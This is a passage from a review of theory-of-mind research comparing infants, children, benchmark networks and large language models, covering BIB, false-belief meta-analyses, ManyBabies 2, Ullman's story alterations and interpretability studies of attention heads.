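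AGENT and BIB leave out beliefs, which newer benchmarks have begun to cover. *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention* extends the infant-style approach to beliefs and to social relations between actors. *SVBench* (2025) turns psychology experiments into prompts for video-generating models, which must produce a five- to ten-second clip in which people behave sensibly. A vision-language model scores the clips, so its perceptual errors can affect the results.

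*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) introduces GridToM, a set of gridworld videos with questions about what an actor believes. Given both video and text, GPT-4o and Doubao-1.5-Vision-Pro answered 100% of the first-order false-belief questions correctly, compared with 99.9% for humans. But multimodal models generally did poorly on the matching true-belief questions, in which the actor's belief is correct. A model that always predicts that the actor is mistaken would produce this pattern, and it would score 100% on a benchmark with only false-belief questions.

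## Infants and children facing unfamiliar actors and scenes

The designers of BIB took its correct answers from infant studies, but those studies used a mixture of live hands, puppets and animations, so it was unclear whether infants would respond the same way to BIB itself. *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) tested 11-month-olds on BIB's videos and ran the three original BIB networks on the same videos.

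### Eleven-month-olds on six BIB tasks

The infants watched BIB's overhead videos of moving shapes at home over Zoom, while their caregivers kept their eyes closed. The last frame of each video stayed on screen until the infant looked away or a minute had passed.

The first experiment used two tasks, with 24 infants in each. Infants looked longer when an actor switched to a different object after the two objects had swapped places (p = .040). They also looked longer when an actor that had moved efficiently took a detour it no longer needed (p = .016). The 2.60 printed as an F statistic for the detour result is probably a t statistic, because a t of 2.60 gives the reported p-value, while an F of 2.60 would give about .12.

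The second experiment, which the researchers preregistered, included 58 infants and 288 sessions across six tasks. Each task had data from 47 to 49 infants, and 32 infants completed all six. The table gives the standardised difference in looking time (the average difference divided by its standard deviation across infants), calculated from the reported F values. A negative number means infants looked longer at the outcome that should have been less surprising.

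| Outcome that should be surprising | Infants' difference | p | Networks on the same videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor switches objects after they swap places | 0.29 | .049 | One expected the same place, two had no expectation |
| Efficient actor takes a needless detour | 0.41 | .008 | Surprised, more strongly than infants |
| Original actor switches objects, compared with a new actor choosing that object | −0.26 | .071 | No difference |
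| Actor switches objects although its usual one is still reachable | About 0 | .891 | One was surprised |
| Inefficient actor stays inefficient | 0.23 | .119 | Not surprised |
| Actor fetches a key it doesn't need | About 0 | .853 | Surprised, but only when there was no barrier |

The detour result is fairly secure. The object result is only just significant at the usual .05 threshold, and would not be significant after correction for six tests. But it repeats the first experiment's finding and is consistent with Woodward's earlier study of reaching hands. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that 11-month-olds can apply an expectation about objects and goals to a kind of scene they have probably never seen.

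These effects are still small. If the differences in looking time follow a normal distribution, an effect of 0.29 means that about 61% of infants looked longer at the surprising clip, and an effect of 0.41 means about 66% did. A network with pairwise accuracy in this range would look mediocre. But infants' looking times also vary for reasons unrelated to the actor, so the percentages probably understate how many infants had the expectation. Testing over Zoom may have weakened the effects further. The psychologist Lucie Zimmer, in a 2025 doctoral thesis, cites a meta-analysis in which online studies of children found largely the same results as laboratory studies, but somewhat smaller effects.

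### Do infants expect an inefficient actor to become efficient?

Stojnić and colleagues write, when comparing infants with networks, that infants expect efficient movement even from an actor that has always moved inefficiently. The evidence for this is weak. Infants did not reliably look longer when the inefficient actor took another inefficient path (p = .119). The researchers also compared this task with the one that used an efficient actor and found no evidence that infants reacted differently to the two actors (p = .484).

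If the true effect were 0.41 for the efficient actor and zero for the inefficient one, this comparison, with fewer than 50 infants per task, would detect the difference only about half the time. The results for the inefficient actor are consistent with infants having no expectation, but also with their having one as strong as they showed for the efficient actor.

When discussing the infant results alone, Stojnić and colleagues more cautiously suggest that the test scenes may have produced an expectation of efficiency only weakly, or in only some infants. In earlier studies, infants did not expect a previously inefficient actor to become efficient when an obstacle present during familiarisation disappeared, but they did when a new obstacle appeared. BIB's task changes both the number and the position of the obstacles, so it falls somewhere between these two cases.

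Hein and Diepold partly excused their video transformer's score of 34.1% on this task by saying that infants expect both actors to be efficient. Infants may expect this, but the experiment doesn't establish it, so the infant data can't show what a network ought to do.

### Accuracy and resemblance to infants

Stojnić and colleagues also calculated an overall distance between each network's responses and the infants'. They expressed looking times and prediction errors in standard deviations from each task's average, then compared the average values for the surprising outcomes. The networks' distances from the infants were .297, .319 and .492. A hypothetical baseline with no expectations, which gave the same surprise score for every outcome, had a distance of .143, so by this measure it was closer to the infants than any of the networks.

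This comparison, which the researchers had not planned in advance, is weaker evidence against the networks than it seems. The baseline scores zero on every task, so its distance from the infants is just the typical size of the infants' own reactions, which were small because looking times vary so much. A network without that variability will be far from the infants whenever it has a consistent expectation, even a correct one. For example, an observer that was always more surprised by the right clip, and whose surprise otherwise varied little, would average close to 1 on every task and have a distance of at least .85 from the infants. HBToM, the Bayesian model that scored above 94% on all six kinds of test, would probably be farther from the infants than any of the three networks.

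Infants, HBToM and the networks all expected an efficient actor to take the direct path. When the objects were swapped, infants and HBToM expected the actor to follow the object to its new location, but the networks did not. This is the clearest case in which infants generalised better than the networks, and it fits the view that infants, like HBToM, start by assuming that goals are objects.

On the other four tasks, HBToM passed, but infants showed no reliable difference in looking time. In the new-actor task, infants tended to look longer at the clip that HBToM scored as less surprising. Tan and colleagues let HBToM adjust to an actor's inefficiency because earlier research suggested that infants do so, but the BIB results neither confirm nor refute this.

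HBToM's accuracy measures how often it gives the answers BIB's designers consider sensible, not how well it predicts what infants will do. Making HBToM more like an infant might require lowering its score. For instance, it could carry over only part of an actor's preference when the layout changes, or require more evidence before inferring that an actor is inefficient. Researchers could then check whether the altered model predicts the size of infants' reactions, including those close to zero.

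None of the networks' successes clearly went beyond the infants'. One network showed more surprise when an actor abandoned an object it could still reach, but the same network had failed to track preferences on the simpler tasks. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that it had learned only that walls block objects and that actors go to objects. With one object walled off, those two rules would predict that the actor goes to the other, whatever it prefers. On the key task, the networks no longer succeeded when an irrelevant barrier was present.

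### Why infants may have shown no difference

Infants may fail to look longer at the surprising clip for reasons that have little to do with how they understand actors. In the new-actor task, the new actor first appeared in the clip that was meant to be unsurprising, so infants may have looked at it just because it was new. Earlier studies that found infants tracking each actor's goals separately had put the new actor in both test clips, which cancels out this effect.

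The change in the scene may itself have surprised infants when the actor's usual object became unreachable. Infants may also have thought the actor was now in a different place, and so had no reason to expect the same preference. Stojnić and colleagues draw this idea from a 2009 study of ten-month-olds by Jessica Sommerville and Catharyn Crane.

Consistent with this explanation, the layout stayed the same throughout the eight familiarisation clips in the two tasks that infants passed, but the layout or the position of the goal object kept changing in the other four. Such variety helps a network in training, but an infant who sees only eight clips might take them to show different places. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive. A simple test would be to repeat the object swap after familiarisation clips with varied layouts.

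Infants carry some expectations into quite different scenes. In *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* (2026), infants watched one character help another push a boulder up a hill, while a third pushed them back down. The researchers then tested whether infants expected the helper to help the same character get past a wall. Infants had seen helping and hindering equally often, so familiarity can't explain a difference in what they expected of the helper and the hinderer. The researchers conclude that infants use past helping to infer that one character cares about another.

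Infants in the key task weren't surprised when an actor made an unnecessary trip to the key, perhaps because they didn't know what the key did. Unlike the networks and HBToM, they had only the familiarisation clips to learn from. Their lack of surprise is therefore weak evidence about whether they expect actors to use tools sensibly.

### Learning from one's own actions

In the studies where infants understood tool use, the tool was familiar or the infants had practised with it. For example, infants understand that a person who pulls a cloth may want the toy resting on it. In a 2008 study, Sommerville and colleagues gave ten-month-olds practice at using a cane to pull a toy within reach. These infants later treated another person's use of the cane as directed at the toy, whereas infants who had only watched someone use it did not.

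Sommerville, Woodward and Needham found a similar effect in 2005 with three-month-olds, who can barely grasp objects. The infants wore sticky mittens that let them pick up toys by swiping at them. Afterwards, they looked longer when a person reached for a different toy than when the person reached for the same toy in a new place. Infants who watched the person before trying the mittens showed no such difference.

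These experiments show that a short period of acting can change how an infant interprets somebody else's action, but they don't show that infants need such practice for every new action. *The Relation Between Goal‐Predictive Gaze Behavior and Imitation* (2025) describes two kinds of theory. In one, infants map what they see onto actions they can perform themselves. In the other, they use visible cues, such as an actor that starts moving on its own or an action with an obvious effect. Stojnić and colleagues cite experiments that support the second kind of theory. In these experiments, an object changed colour when an actor touched it, which was enough to help young infants make sense of otherwise unfamiliar actions.

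Both routes give the infant information about what an action achieves. Researchers could therefore change BIB's key task slightly, either by making the key's effect more obvious or by letting infants operate something similar first. If infants then passed, the original failure would have been due to a lack of knowledge about keys rather than a problem in reasoning about actors.

First-person experience seems most likely to help an observer understand someone else when it covers the specific thing the observer has to understand. An infant who uses a cane gains the experience needed to understand another person using one. Michelson and colleagues' networks lacked useful experience of this kind because they never lacked information themselves.

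### False-belief answers between two and five

BIB does not test understanding of beliefs. The best evidence on how children develop this understanding comes from the Sally-Anne test and similar tasks. Wellman, Cross and Watson's *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (2001) collected 591 groups of results from 178 studies in 77 papers. Its main analysis used 362 of these groups, in which children judged someone else's belief. On average, the children answered 98% of the control questions correctly, so few can have failed the tasks because they lost track of the story.

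At two and a half, children gave the wrong answer more than 80% of the time. They were right half the time at about three years and eight months, and reliably above chance from age four. The odds of a correct answer nearly tripled with each year of age (odds ratio 2.94), so a child who was right 50% of the time would be right about 75% of the time a year later.

The youngest children consistently said that the actor would look where the object really was, whereas guessing would have made them right half the time. Baker and colleagues' restricted Bayesian model, in which every actor knows the truth, would make the same mistake, as would a network trained only on well-informed actors. We therefore can't tell from the error alone whether a three-year-old has no concept of a false belief or has one and fails to use it.

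Children's answers were stable across changes that might disrupt a trained network. They did not differ significantly with whether the actor was a doll, a puppet, a picture or a real person, whether children were asked what the actor would think, say or do, or whether the task involved a moved object or a container with unexpected contents. In one unexpected-contents task, a child discovers that a crayon box contains sweets, then says what somebody who hasn't looked inside will think is in it. A rule such as "people look where they last saw the object" solves moved-object tasks such as the Sally-Anne test, but not the crayon-box task.

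These comparisons involve different groups of children, so they can't show that any one child succeeds across all the tasks. However, *Actions do not speak louder than words* (2020) describes decades of research in which children began to succeed on superficially different tasks at around the same time, and success on one task was correlated with success on others. This is better evidence of a general ability than a high score on any single task.

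Children did do better if the story made the actor's belief more prominent, if somebody moved the object to trick the actor, or if the children helped move it. Removing the object altogether helped most, for example by having someone eat the chocolate, so that there was no real location to point to. This multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.17, about as much as being eight or nine months older. But all four changes helped younger and older children to a similar degree. Wellman and colleagues therefore reject the idea that three-year-olds understand false beliefs and fail only because the usual tasks are too demanding. If that were true, easier tasks should have closed much of the gap between the ages.

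The meta-analysis also found that children were no better at reporting their own earlier false beliefs than at predicting someone else's. For example, a three-year-old who has just been fooled by the crayon box will often claim to have known about the sweets all along. David Sobel later updated this part of the analysis for unexpected-contents tasks and found clearer evidence that the difference in children's performance on the two questions changes with age, so they may not do equally well on both throughout development.

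Performance also varied between countries. At the same age, the odds of success were 2.27 times as high in Australia as in the United States, and 1.48 times as high in the United States as in Japan. Children improved with age at a similar rate in each country. The differences might reflect what children hear and do in each country, but the studies also recruited different kinds of families, so country is at best a rough measure of experience.

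### The dispute over infants and toddlers

From 2005 onwards, a series of experiments seemed to show that children understand false beliefs long before they can answer questions about them. One type measures anticipatory looking. A video shows an actor about to search for an object, and an eye-tracker records where the child looks before the actor moves. In a 2007 study by Southgate, Senju and Csibra, 25-month-olds looked towards the place where the actor wrongly believed the object to be.

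Later attempts to repeat this result have mostly failed. *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* (Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues, 2018) reports two failed replications, the first with 48 two- to three-year-olds and the second, which was preregistered, with 78 children aged 25 months. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (Kampis, Kármán and colleagues, 2021) reports another failure, with 160 children, using the original videos and following the original procedure as closely as possible. Two of the original researchers took part, so the failure is hard to blame on unfamiliarity with the method.

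In the study by Kampis and colleagues, only about half of the children looked towards the actor's destination even when they didn't need to consider the actor's beliefs. The videos didn't prompt the children to predict what the actor would do, so the test couldn't show whether they understood false beliefs. The failed replication is a good reason not to rely on the original result, but it is much weaker evidence that two-year-olds can't understand false beliefs.

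Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) point out that children could pass some of these tests by tracking only whether an actor knows something. They may stop expecting an uninformed actor to go to the right place, without representing the wrong place the actor has in mind. Similarly, training on ignorant actors might have been enough to produce ToMnet's apparent success with false beliefs.

Where a child looks may also have nothing to do with the actor. In *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months* (2025), 18-month-olds looked towards an object's true location before it reappeared, and did so to the same extent whether the actor had a true or a false belief. These looks reflected the infants' own memory, which this part of the experiment was designed to measure. To measure predictions about an actor, researchers therefore have to separate where the actor will appear from where the object is.

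### ManyBabies 2

*Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025) reports the first results of ManyBabies 2, a collaboration of 47 laboratories. The study is the largest so far, with 521 toddlers between 18 and 27 months old and 703 adults. To solve these problems one at a time, the team began with the difference between knowledge and ignorance and left false beliefs for a later study.

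In the animations, a bear chases a mouse through a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, with a box at each exit. The mouse leaves by one exit and hides in the box there. When the bear follows it into the tunnel, an observer who understands the chase should look towards the exit nearest the mouse. After four trials like this, the mouse moves from one box to the other. The bear either watches it move or is outside and doesn't see it. The bear then enters the tunnel and the video freezes for four seconds. The researchers measured only looks at the exits, since children might look at a box just because the mouse was inside.

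Toddlers and adults both anticipated the bear's path in the first four trials, so this time the videos did prompt predictions. Zimmer, one of the collaborators, gives the detailed results. The table shows the time spent looking at the exit nearest the mouse as a share of the time spent looking at either exit, calculated from the fitted statistical models.

| Observer | Bear knows where the mouse is | Bear doesn't know |
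|---|---|---|
| Adults | 58% | 38% |
| Toddlers | 56% | 66% |

The adults behaved as predicted. They even tended to expect an ignorant bear to choose the wrong exit, although a bear that knows nothing could equally well choose the right one. The toddlers did the opposite of what the researchers predicted, looking more towards the mouse's exit when the bear was ignorant. The Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit a model with a difference than one without, was 21 for the toddlers' looking times but only 2.4 for the direction of their first look. A Bayes factor over 10 counts as strong evidence.

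A toddler who ignored the bear's knowledge and looked towards the mouse should have behaved the same way in both conditions, so the reversal needs a further explanation. The researchers found no sign that the reversal depended on age or on how well a toddler had anticipated the bear's earlier movements, but they suggest several other possible explanations.

- The time between the mouse's first hiding place and the test was slightly longer when the bear was ignorant, so toddlers may have remembered the first hiding place less well.
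- The version with a knowledgeable bear required toddlers to follow two animals at once. Adults looked back and forth between them more often than toddlers did, and did so most when the bear was watching.
- Toddlers may have lost interest in the knowledgeable bear, since the earlier trials had also shown a bear that knew where to go.
- Toddlers may have understood the bear's ignorance very well, and looked at the mouse's exit because they expected the mouse to give the bear a hint.

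Under the fourth explanation, toddlers understand more than they would need to in order to show the adults' pattern, while the other explanations involve memory, attention or boredom. Nothing in the data directly supports the fourth explanation, but the researchers could test it with a mouse that doesn't want the bear to find it. Until they do, the result is a poor basis for claims about what toddlers understand. It is still a reason not to treat the early false-belief findings as settled, since toddlers failed to show the expected pattern on what should be an easier distinction.

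*What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) reviews the first decade of ManyBabies, a series of large infant studies. The first project confirmed that infants prefer the sing-song way adults often speak to babies. The next three gave null results or the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. Larger samples made the averages more precise, but they didn't show whether an infant who looks longer is surprised, interested or confused.

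Some evidence suggests that toddlers notice differences in knowledge when a speaker points them out. In another of Zimmer's experiments, two animated characters indicated different boxes, and a narrator said that one "knows" and the other "thinks" an object is inside. The researchers tested 199 children at 27 months and 131 at 36 months. Before the narrator asked where the object was, children at both ages looked more at the box chosen by the character who "knows". After the question, they looked more at the other box, though this effect was smaller. The children responded to the difference between the two words, but the switch makes it hard to say how they understood it.

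### Training children on false beliefs

Children gain both experience and general maturity as they get older, so their improvement between ages three and five doesn't show what they learn from. Training studies separate experience from maturity by giving some children extra practice and comparing them with others of the same age.

In a 1996 study by Virginia Slaughter and Alison Gopnik, one group of children practised reasoning about beliefs, another practised reasoning about desires and perception, and a control group worked on a task about numbers. Both of the first two groups later did better than the control group on false-belief questions. The children who practised with desires and perception had no direct training on beliefs, so their improvement is a case of transfer.

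In a 2003 study, Courtney Hale and Helen Tager-Flusberg trained 60 preschoolers, some on false-belief stories and others on sentences that contain one statement inside another, such as "Anna said that she fed the dog". Both kinds of training improved performance on theory-of-mind tasks, but training on the stories didn't improve the children's grasp of the sentences. Learning sentences about what people say may therefore help children reason about what people think, but it can't be the only way they learn to do so.

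A 2016 meta-analysis by Stefan Hofmann and colleagues covered 45 training experiments with 1,529 children. Trained children outperformed controls by an average of 0.75 standard deviations, a substantial effect. The average combines different kinds of training and different final tests, so it is less informative about transfer than experiments that test children on something they didn't practise.

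The children's transfer from desires to beliefs looks broader than what most of the networks achieved, but the children already had years of experience with other people, and many were close to the age at which they would have passed without training. A few sessions may have helped them apply what they already partly understood.

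## Language models on altered and unfamiliar stories

It is hard to know which stories are new to a language model, as it is with a child, because most developers don't publish the vast amounts of text they use for training. That text almost certainly includes the Sally-Anne story, papers and textbooks that explain the right answer, and a lot of fiction in which characters are mistaken about something. A model that answers correctly about a new story may have worked out what the character believes, or it may have matched the story to one from its training.

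Writing new stories only partly solves this, because a story can be new in every word and still follow a familiar template. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) uses OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, whose training data researchers can search. An extensive search of that data found none of the 12 test scenarios, which rules out memorised answers to those stories but not a memorised template. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* that even this check is virtually impossible for closed models.

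### Kosinski's tasks and Ullman's alterations

The dispute over language models began in early 2023. Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave several models 40 false-belief tasks. A January 2022 version of GPT-3 solved 70% of them, a score Kosinski compared to that of six-year-olds.

A model could pass such tasks by assuming that the character is always wrong, so Kosinski made them much stricter in the revised paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023). Each task contains a false-belief story, three closely matched stories in which the character's belief is correct, and reversed versions of all four. Every story comes with one question about reality and one about the character's belief. A model solves the task only if it answers all 16 questions correctly.

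Under this rule, GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, and two GPT-3.5 models solved 20%. Even the lower score can reflect high accuracy on individual questions. A model that answered each question correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would solve only 0.9¹⁶, or 19%, of the tasks. To solve 75%, it would need to answer each question correctly about 98% of the time.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, responded to the first version of Kosinski's paper by changing its stories. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and can't see inside, but reads the label. Sam should therefore believe the bag contains chocolate, and GPT-3.5 gave this answer a probability of 99%. Ullman then changed the bag to transparent plastic. Sam can now see the popcorn, so the label shouldn't matter, but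 GPT-3.5 still gave chocolate a probability of 95%.

At least two shortcuts would produce this mistake. A model might repeat the label, or it might name whatever isn't in the bag. Both give the right answer in the original story. The table shows the answer each would give in the altered story and in Kosinski's three control stories.

| Story | Correct answer | Rule: what the label says | Rule: what isn't in the bag |
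|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" | Chocolate | Chocolate | Chocolate |
| Transparent bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" | Popcorn | Chocolate | Chocolate |
| Opaque bag of popcorn labelled "popcorn" | Popcorn | Popcorn | Chocolate |
| Sam looks inside before reading "chocolate" | Popcorn | Chocolate | Chocolate |
| A cousin tells Sam to ignore the "chocolate" label | Popcorn | Chocolate | Chocolate |

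GPT-4 gave the right answer at least 88% of the time in the original story and in all three controls, so it wasn't simply following either rule. GPT-3.5 may well have been simply following one of them, since it still answered "chocolate" when Sam couldn't read, when a trusted friend had told Sam about the popcorn, and when Sam had filled the bag and written the label.

Ullman also altered a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. When asked where Mark thinks the cat is, GPT-3.5 gave the basket a probability of 99%, although Mark had put the cat in the box himself. A model would make this mistake if it had learned that characters in such stories expect to find things where they used to be. The mistake doesn't involve transparency or any other physical detail.

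Ullman argues that failures like these should count for more than a high average. A machine might answer a hundred easy multiplication questions correctly and then fail completely on 213 × 261. It would score over 99%, but the failure would suggest that it had memorised answers instead of learning to multiply. This is a good reason to take failures seriously, but someone who has learned to multiply can also get 213 × 261 wrong by slipping on a single step, so it matters which step went wrong.

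### From seeing to knowing

*Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2024) spells out one implication of the story at a time to find the step that fails with transparent containers. In its stories, Anna is delighted to find a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam", and the model must say which of the two she loves eating. The table shows how often each model was right. Guessing would score 50%.

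| Change to the story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 22% | 20% |
| "See-through" replaces "transparent" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 18% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| Anna looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| Anna reads the label, looks at the container and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |

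GPT-4 did no better when the story explained "transparent" by saying outright that anyone could see inside the bag. This counts against a common explanation of the errors. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, suggest that models have trouble with these stories because they have never seen a transparent bag. GPT-4 failed to infer that Anna would look at the contents while reading the label, and would then know what they were.

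Pi and colleagues conclude that the errors may come from a lack of common sense rather than an inability to represent beliefs. The results partly support this. GPT-4 usually ignored the misleading label once the story stated that Anna recognised the contents, so it wasn't just matching the story to a template. But "recognises what is inside" comes close to stating what Anna believes. The researchers acknowledge that "recognises" may have been too strong a hint, and that the extra sentence draws attention to the right answer.

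It is also debatable whether working out what someone can see is separate from theory of mind. Baker and colleagues' Bayesian model of theory of mind includes this step, which GPT-4 seems to have had trouble with. Pi and colleagues examined only the transparent container, so their explanation doesn't cover GPT-3.5's mistake about Mark.

### Scores of newer models

*Agentic Large Language Models*, an overview from October 2026, concludes that frontier models match people on many theory-of-mind tests but still fail after simple changes to the format. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) gives the most detailed recent scores on Ullman's alterations. It covers GPT-5 and other models released in 2025, most of them reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before answering. Newer models have since overtaken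 them.

De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories for each alteration, in case the models had trained on Ullman's. To get full marks, a model had to give a correct explanation as well as a correct answer. The models did well on most alterations but almost always failed on two.

| Model | Five alterations (10 questions) | Transparent containers, or "on" instead of "in", in the moved-object story (4 questions) |
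|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90% | 0% |
| Grok-3-mini | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 25% |
| Claude, without reasoning | 70% | 0% |

The five alterations in the middle column include a see-through box with a misleading label, so the best-known failure of 2023 has largely disappeared. The right-hand column is harder to interpret. In one of its stories, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. De Haan and colleagues count "Adu will look on the suitcase" as correct, because the flower is in plain view when he returns. A summary of Claude's reasoning describes the story as a classic false-belief task and concludes that Adu will look on the chest.

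Claude may have been applying the familiar template. But the story says that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, and it leaves out the sentence in Ullman's version where the character looks around the room. A careful reader could answer that Adu still thinks the flower is on the chest as he walks in. The researchers report no human answers to these stories, so the zeros are weak evidence of a failure to reason about beliefs.

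Reasoning can also make a model attribute false beliefs too often. De Haan and colleagues reproduce earlier results on ParaphrasedToMi, a set of reworded stories similar to the Sally-Anne test. Its questions cover both false and true beliefs.

| Model | False beliefs | True beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% |
| o3-mini, little reasoning | 62.5% | 65.5% |
| o3-mini, much reasoning | 99.5% | 28.5% |
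| o1, little reasoning | 98.5% | 37.0% |
| o1, much reasoning | 97.0% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% |

With more reasoning, o3-mini became almost perfect on questions about false beliefs but much worse on those about true beliefs, so its average stayed at 64%. It answered more often that the character was mistaken, but got no better at distinguishing false beliefs from true ones. In contrast, o1 improved on true beliefs when it reasoned for longer. These models are older, but as with GridToM, their high scores on false beliefs would be misleading on their own.

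Some newly generated stories are much harder. ExploreToM, the program discussed earlier as a source of training stories, can also search for stories that a particular model gets wrong. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) cites accuracies of 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B on stories chosen in this way. Because the program selects for difficulty, these scores don't measure how often a model would fail on ordinary stories.

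In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), models and people played repeated games against computer opponents instead of answering questions about stories. In one game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with unfamiliar names for the moves, GPT-5 adapted to increasingly sophisticated opponents and did better than people.

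Payoffs in such games don't directly measure how well a player predicts its opponent, though. When Sohail and colleagues told models in the employee game to predict the employer's choice before making their own, DeepSeek's average payoff rose from 18.0 to 25.1 points per round, even though its predictions were no better than chance.

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether a model can plan and carry out actions that give someone else a particular belief. The reported differences imply that GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the false-belief tasks, people on 55%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 48% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 34%. GPT-5 and Gemini differ more from each other than either does from people, so a general claim about "language models" would be misleading here.

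### What 41 open models learn from text

Trott and colleagues tested 41 language models from five families, all smaller than the leading models and with weights that anyone can download. They wanted to know how much of people's performance on false-belief stories a learner could pick up from text alone.

In each story, John puts an object in one place and someone else moves it, either while John is there or after he has left. The story ends with an unfinished sentence such as "John thinks the book is in the". The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the old and new places. They used 192 versions of 12 stories, varying the order in which the two places were mentioned so that a model couldn't do well by always choosing the first or the last.

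Fourteen of the 41 models made reliably different predictions depending on whether John had seen the move. Average accuracy was 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best models, all versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, reached 74.5%. In an earlier study, 613 adults who each read one story were right 82.7% of the time.

Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of parameters. Neither the amount of training text nor instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, had a significant effect once the researchers accounted for size. The best models, however, had fewer than half as many parameters as the largest one, which had 32 billion.

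The best model's probabilities explained 26% of the variation in people's answers from one version of a story to another. For all 41 models, adding whether John had seen the move greatly improved predictions of people's answers, which would not have happened if the model had already captured everything that affects those answers. The statistics of language, as these models had learned them, therefore explain only part of people's sensitivity to what John knows.

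Both people and models were more likely to choose the old location after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the", whether or not John had seen the move. The effect in people was near the middle of the range for the models. A likely reason, which may fully explain the effect, is that writers often use "thinks" when someone may be wrong, so the word itself is evidence of a mistake. People seem to share this shortcut with models, so the wording of a question can raise scores on false-belief stories while lowering them on true-belief ones.

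These models were fairly small and completed sentences without writing out any reasoning. Larger models might explain more of the human effect, and Trott and colleagues expect that closed frontier models would score higher. They left those models out because nobody outside the companies knows enough about the models' training to say what their success would prove about language.

### Attention heads for anything out of date

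Some researchers have examined the internal activity of language models, as Aru and colleagues recommended. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes earlier work by Zhu and colleagues, who could separately read a character's belief and the true state of the world from the internal activity of two seven-billion-parameter models. This shows that the models contain this information, but not that they use it.

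To find out which information a model uses, Sahin and colleagues changed the internal activity of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and repeated some of the analyses in Gemma-2-27B. They focused on attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. In one pair of stories, Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue, and the owner later drives it to Juniper Lane. Alice watches the move in the first story but misses it in the second. The researchers took one head's output from the first story, inserted it into the model's processing of the second, and measured how far the answer shifted. They repeated this for each of Qwen's 1,920 heads.

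In some pairs, they swapped the streets so that the right answer stayed the same while Alice's belief changed from up to date to out of date. This showed which heads respond to the mismatch between belief and reality, not just to a street name. These heads were mostly in layers 29 to 35 of the network's 48, while the heads that mattered when only the answer changed were mostly in layers 36 to 46. When both changed at once, the sum of the two sets of effects predicted the result with a correlation of 0.98.

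The heads that detect a mismatch also do so when no beliefs are involved. A second set of stories replaces the belief with a photograph of the truck, taken before it moves, and the question is where the photograph shows the truck. A third set uses Python code in which a copy of a list keeps its old values when the original changes. Across all the heads, the effects in the belief stories correlated at 0.76 with those in the photograph stories and at 0.87 with those in the code.

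The researchers then calculated how the activity of 22 of these heads differs between out-of-date and up-to-date photographs, and added this difference to their activity while the model processed stories about beliefs. This shifted the answer towards the alternative location by 23.2 logits, the units used to score possible next words. A difference calculated from the belief stories shifted the answer by 20.9 logits, and one calculated from code by 15.6. The differences transferred less well to the other tasks. On the code task, for example, the difference calculated from belief stories had 36% of the effect of the one calculated from code.

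If a model relies on these heads, it should handle many unfamiliar kinds of outdated information, such as an old map or a sign nobody has changed, even without training on stories about them. Brain imaging suggests that people differ from such a model, since one region on the right side of the brain responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs. But Sahin and colleagues point out that Qwen may also have belief-specific heads that their method didn't find.

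When two characters have different beliefs, the model has to know whose belief the question is about, as well as that something is out of date. A mismatch signal that isn't tied to a particular character could produce GPT-3.5's mistake about Mark and the cat. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the experiments used only three story templates with two possible answers. Sahin and colleagues suggest adding more locations, or two characters with different beliefs.

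### A shared slot for belief and reality

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied simpler texts, such as one in which Anna believes a cup is blue but it is really red. They searched the activity of models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 families for small components that change the model's answer when copied from one text to another.

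The researchers found two kinds of component. One, which they call a slot, holds the colour. A slot component fitted to questions about Anna's belief also changed answers about the real cup, with 87% to 95% of its full effect, so it stores a value without marking it as believed or real. The other, a router, acts at the end of the question and selects which colour the model reports. Copying routers from texts about a different object in a different colour switched the answer between the colour Anna believed and the real one in every case, and never introduced the colour from the other text.

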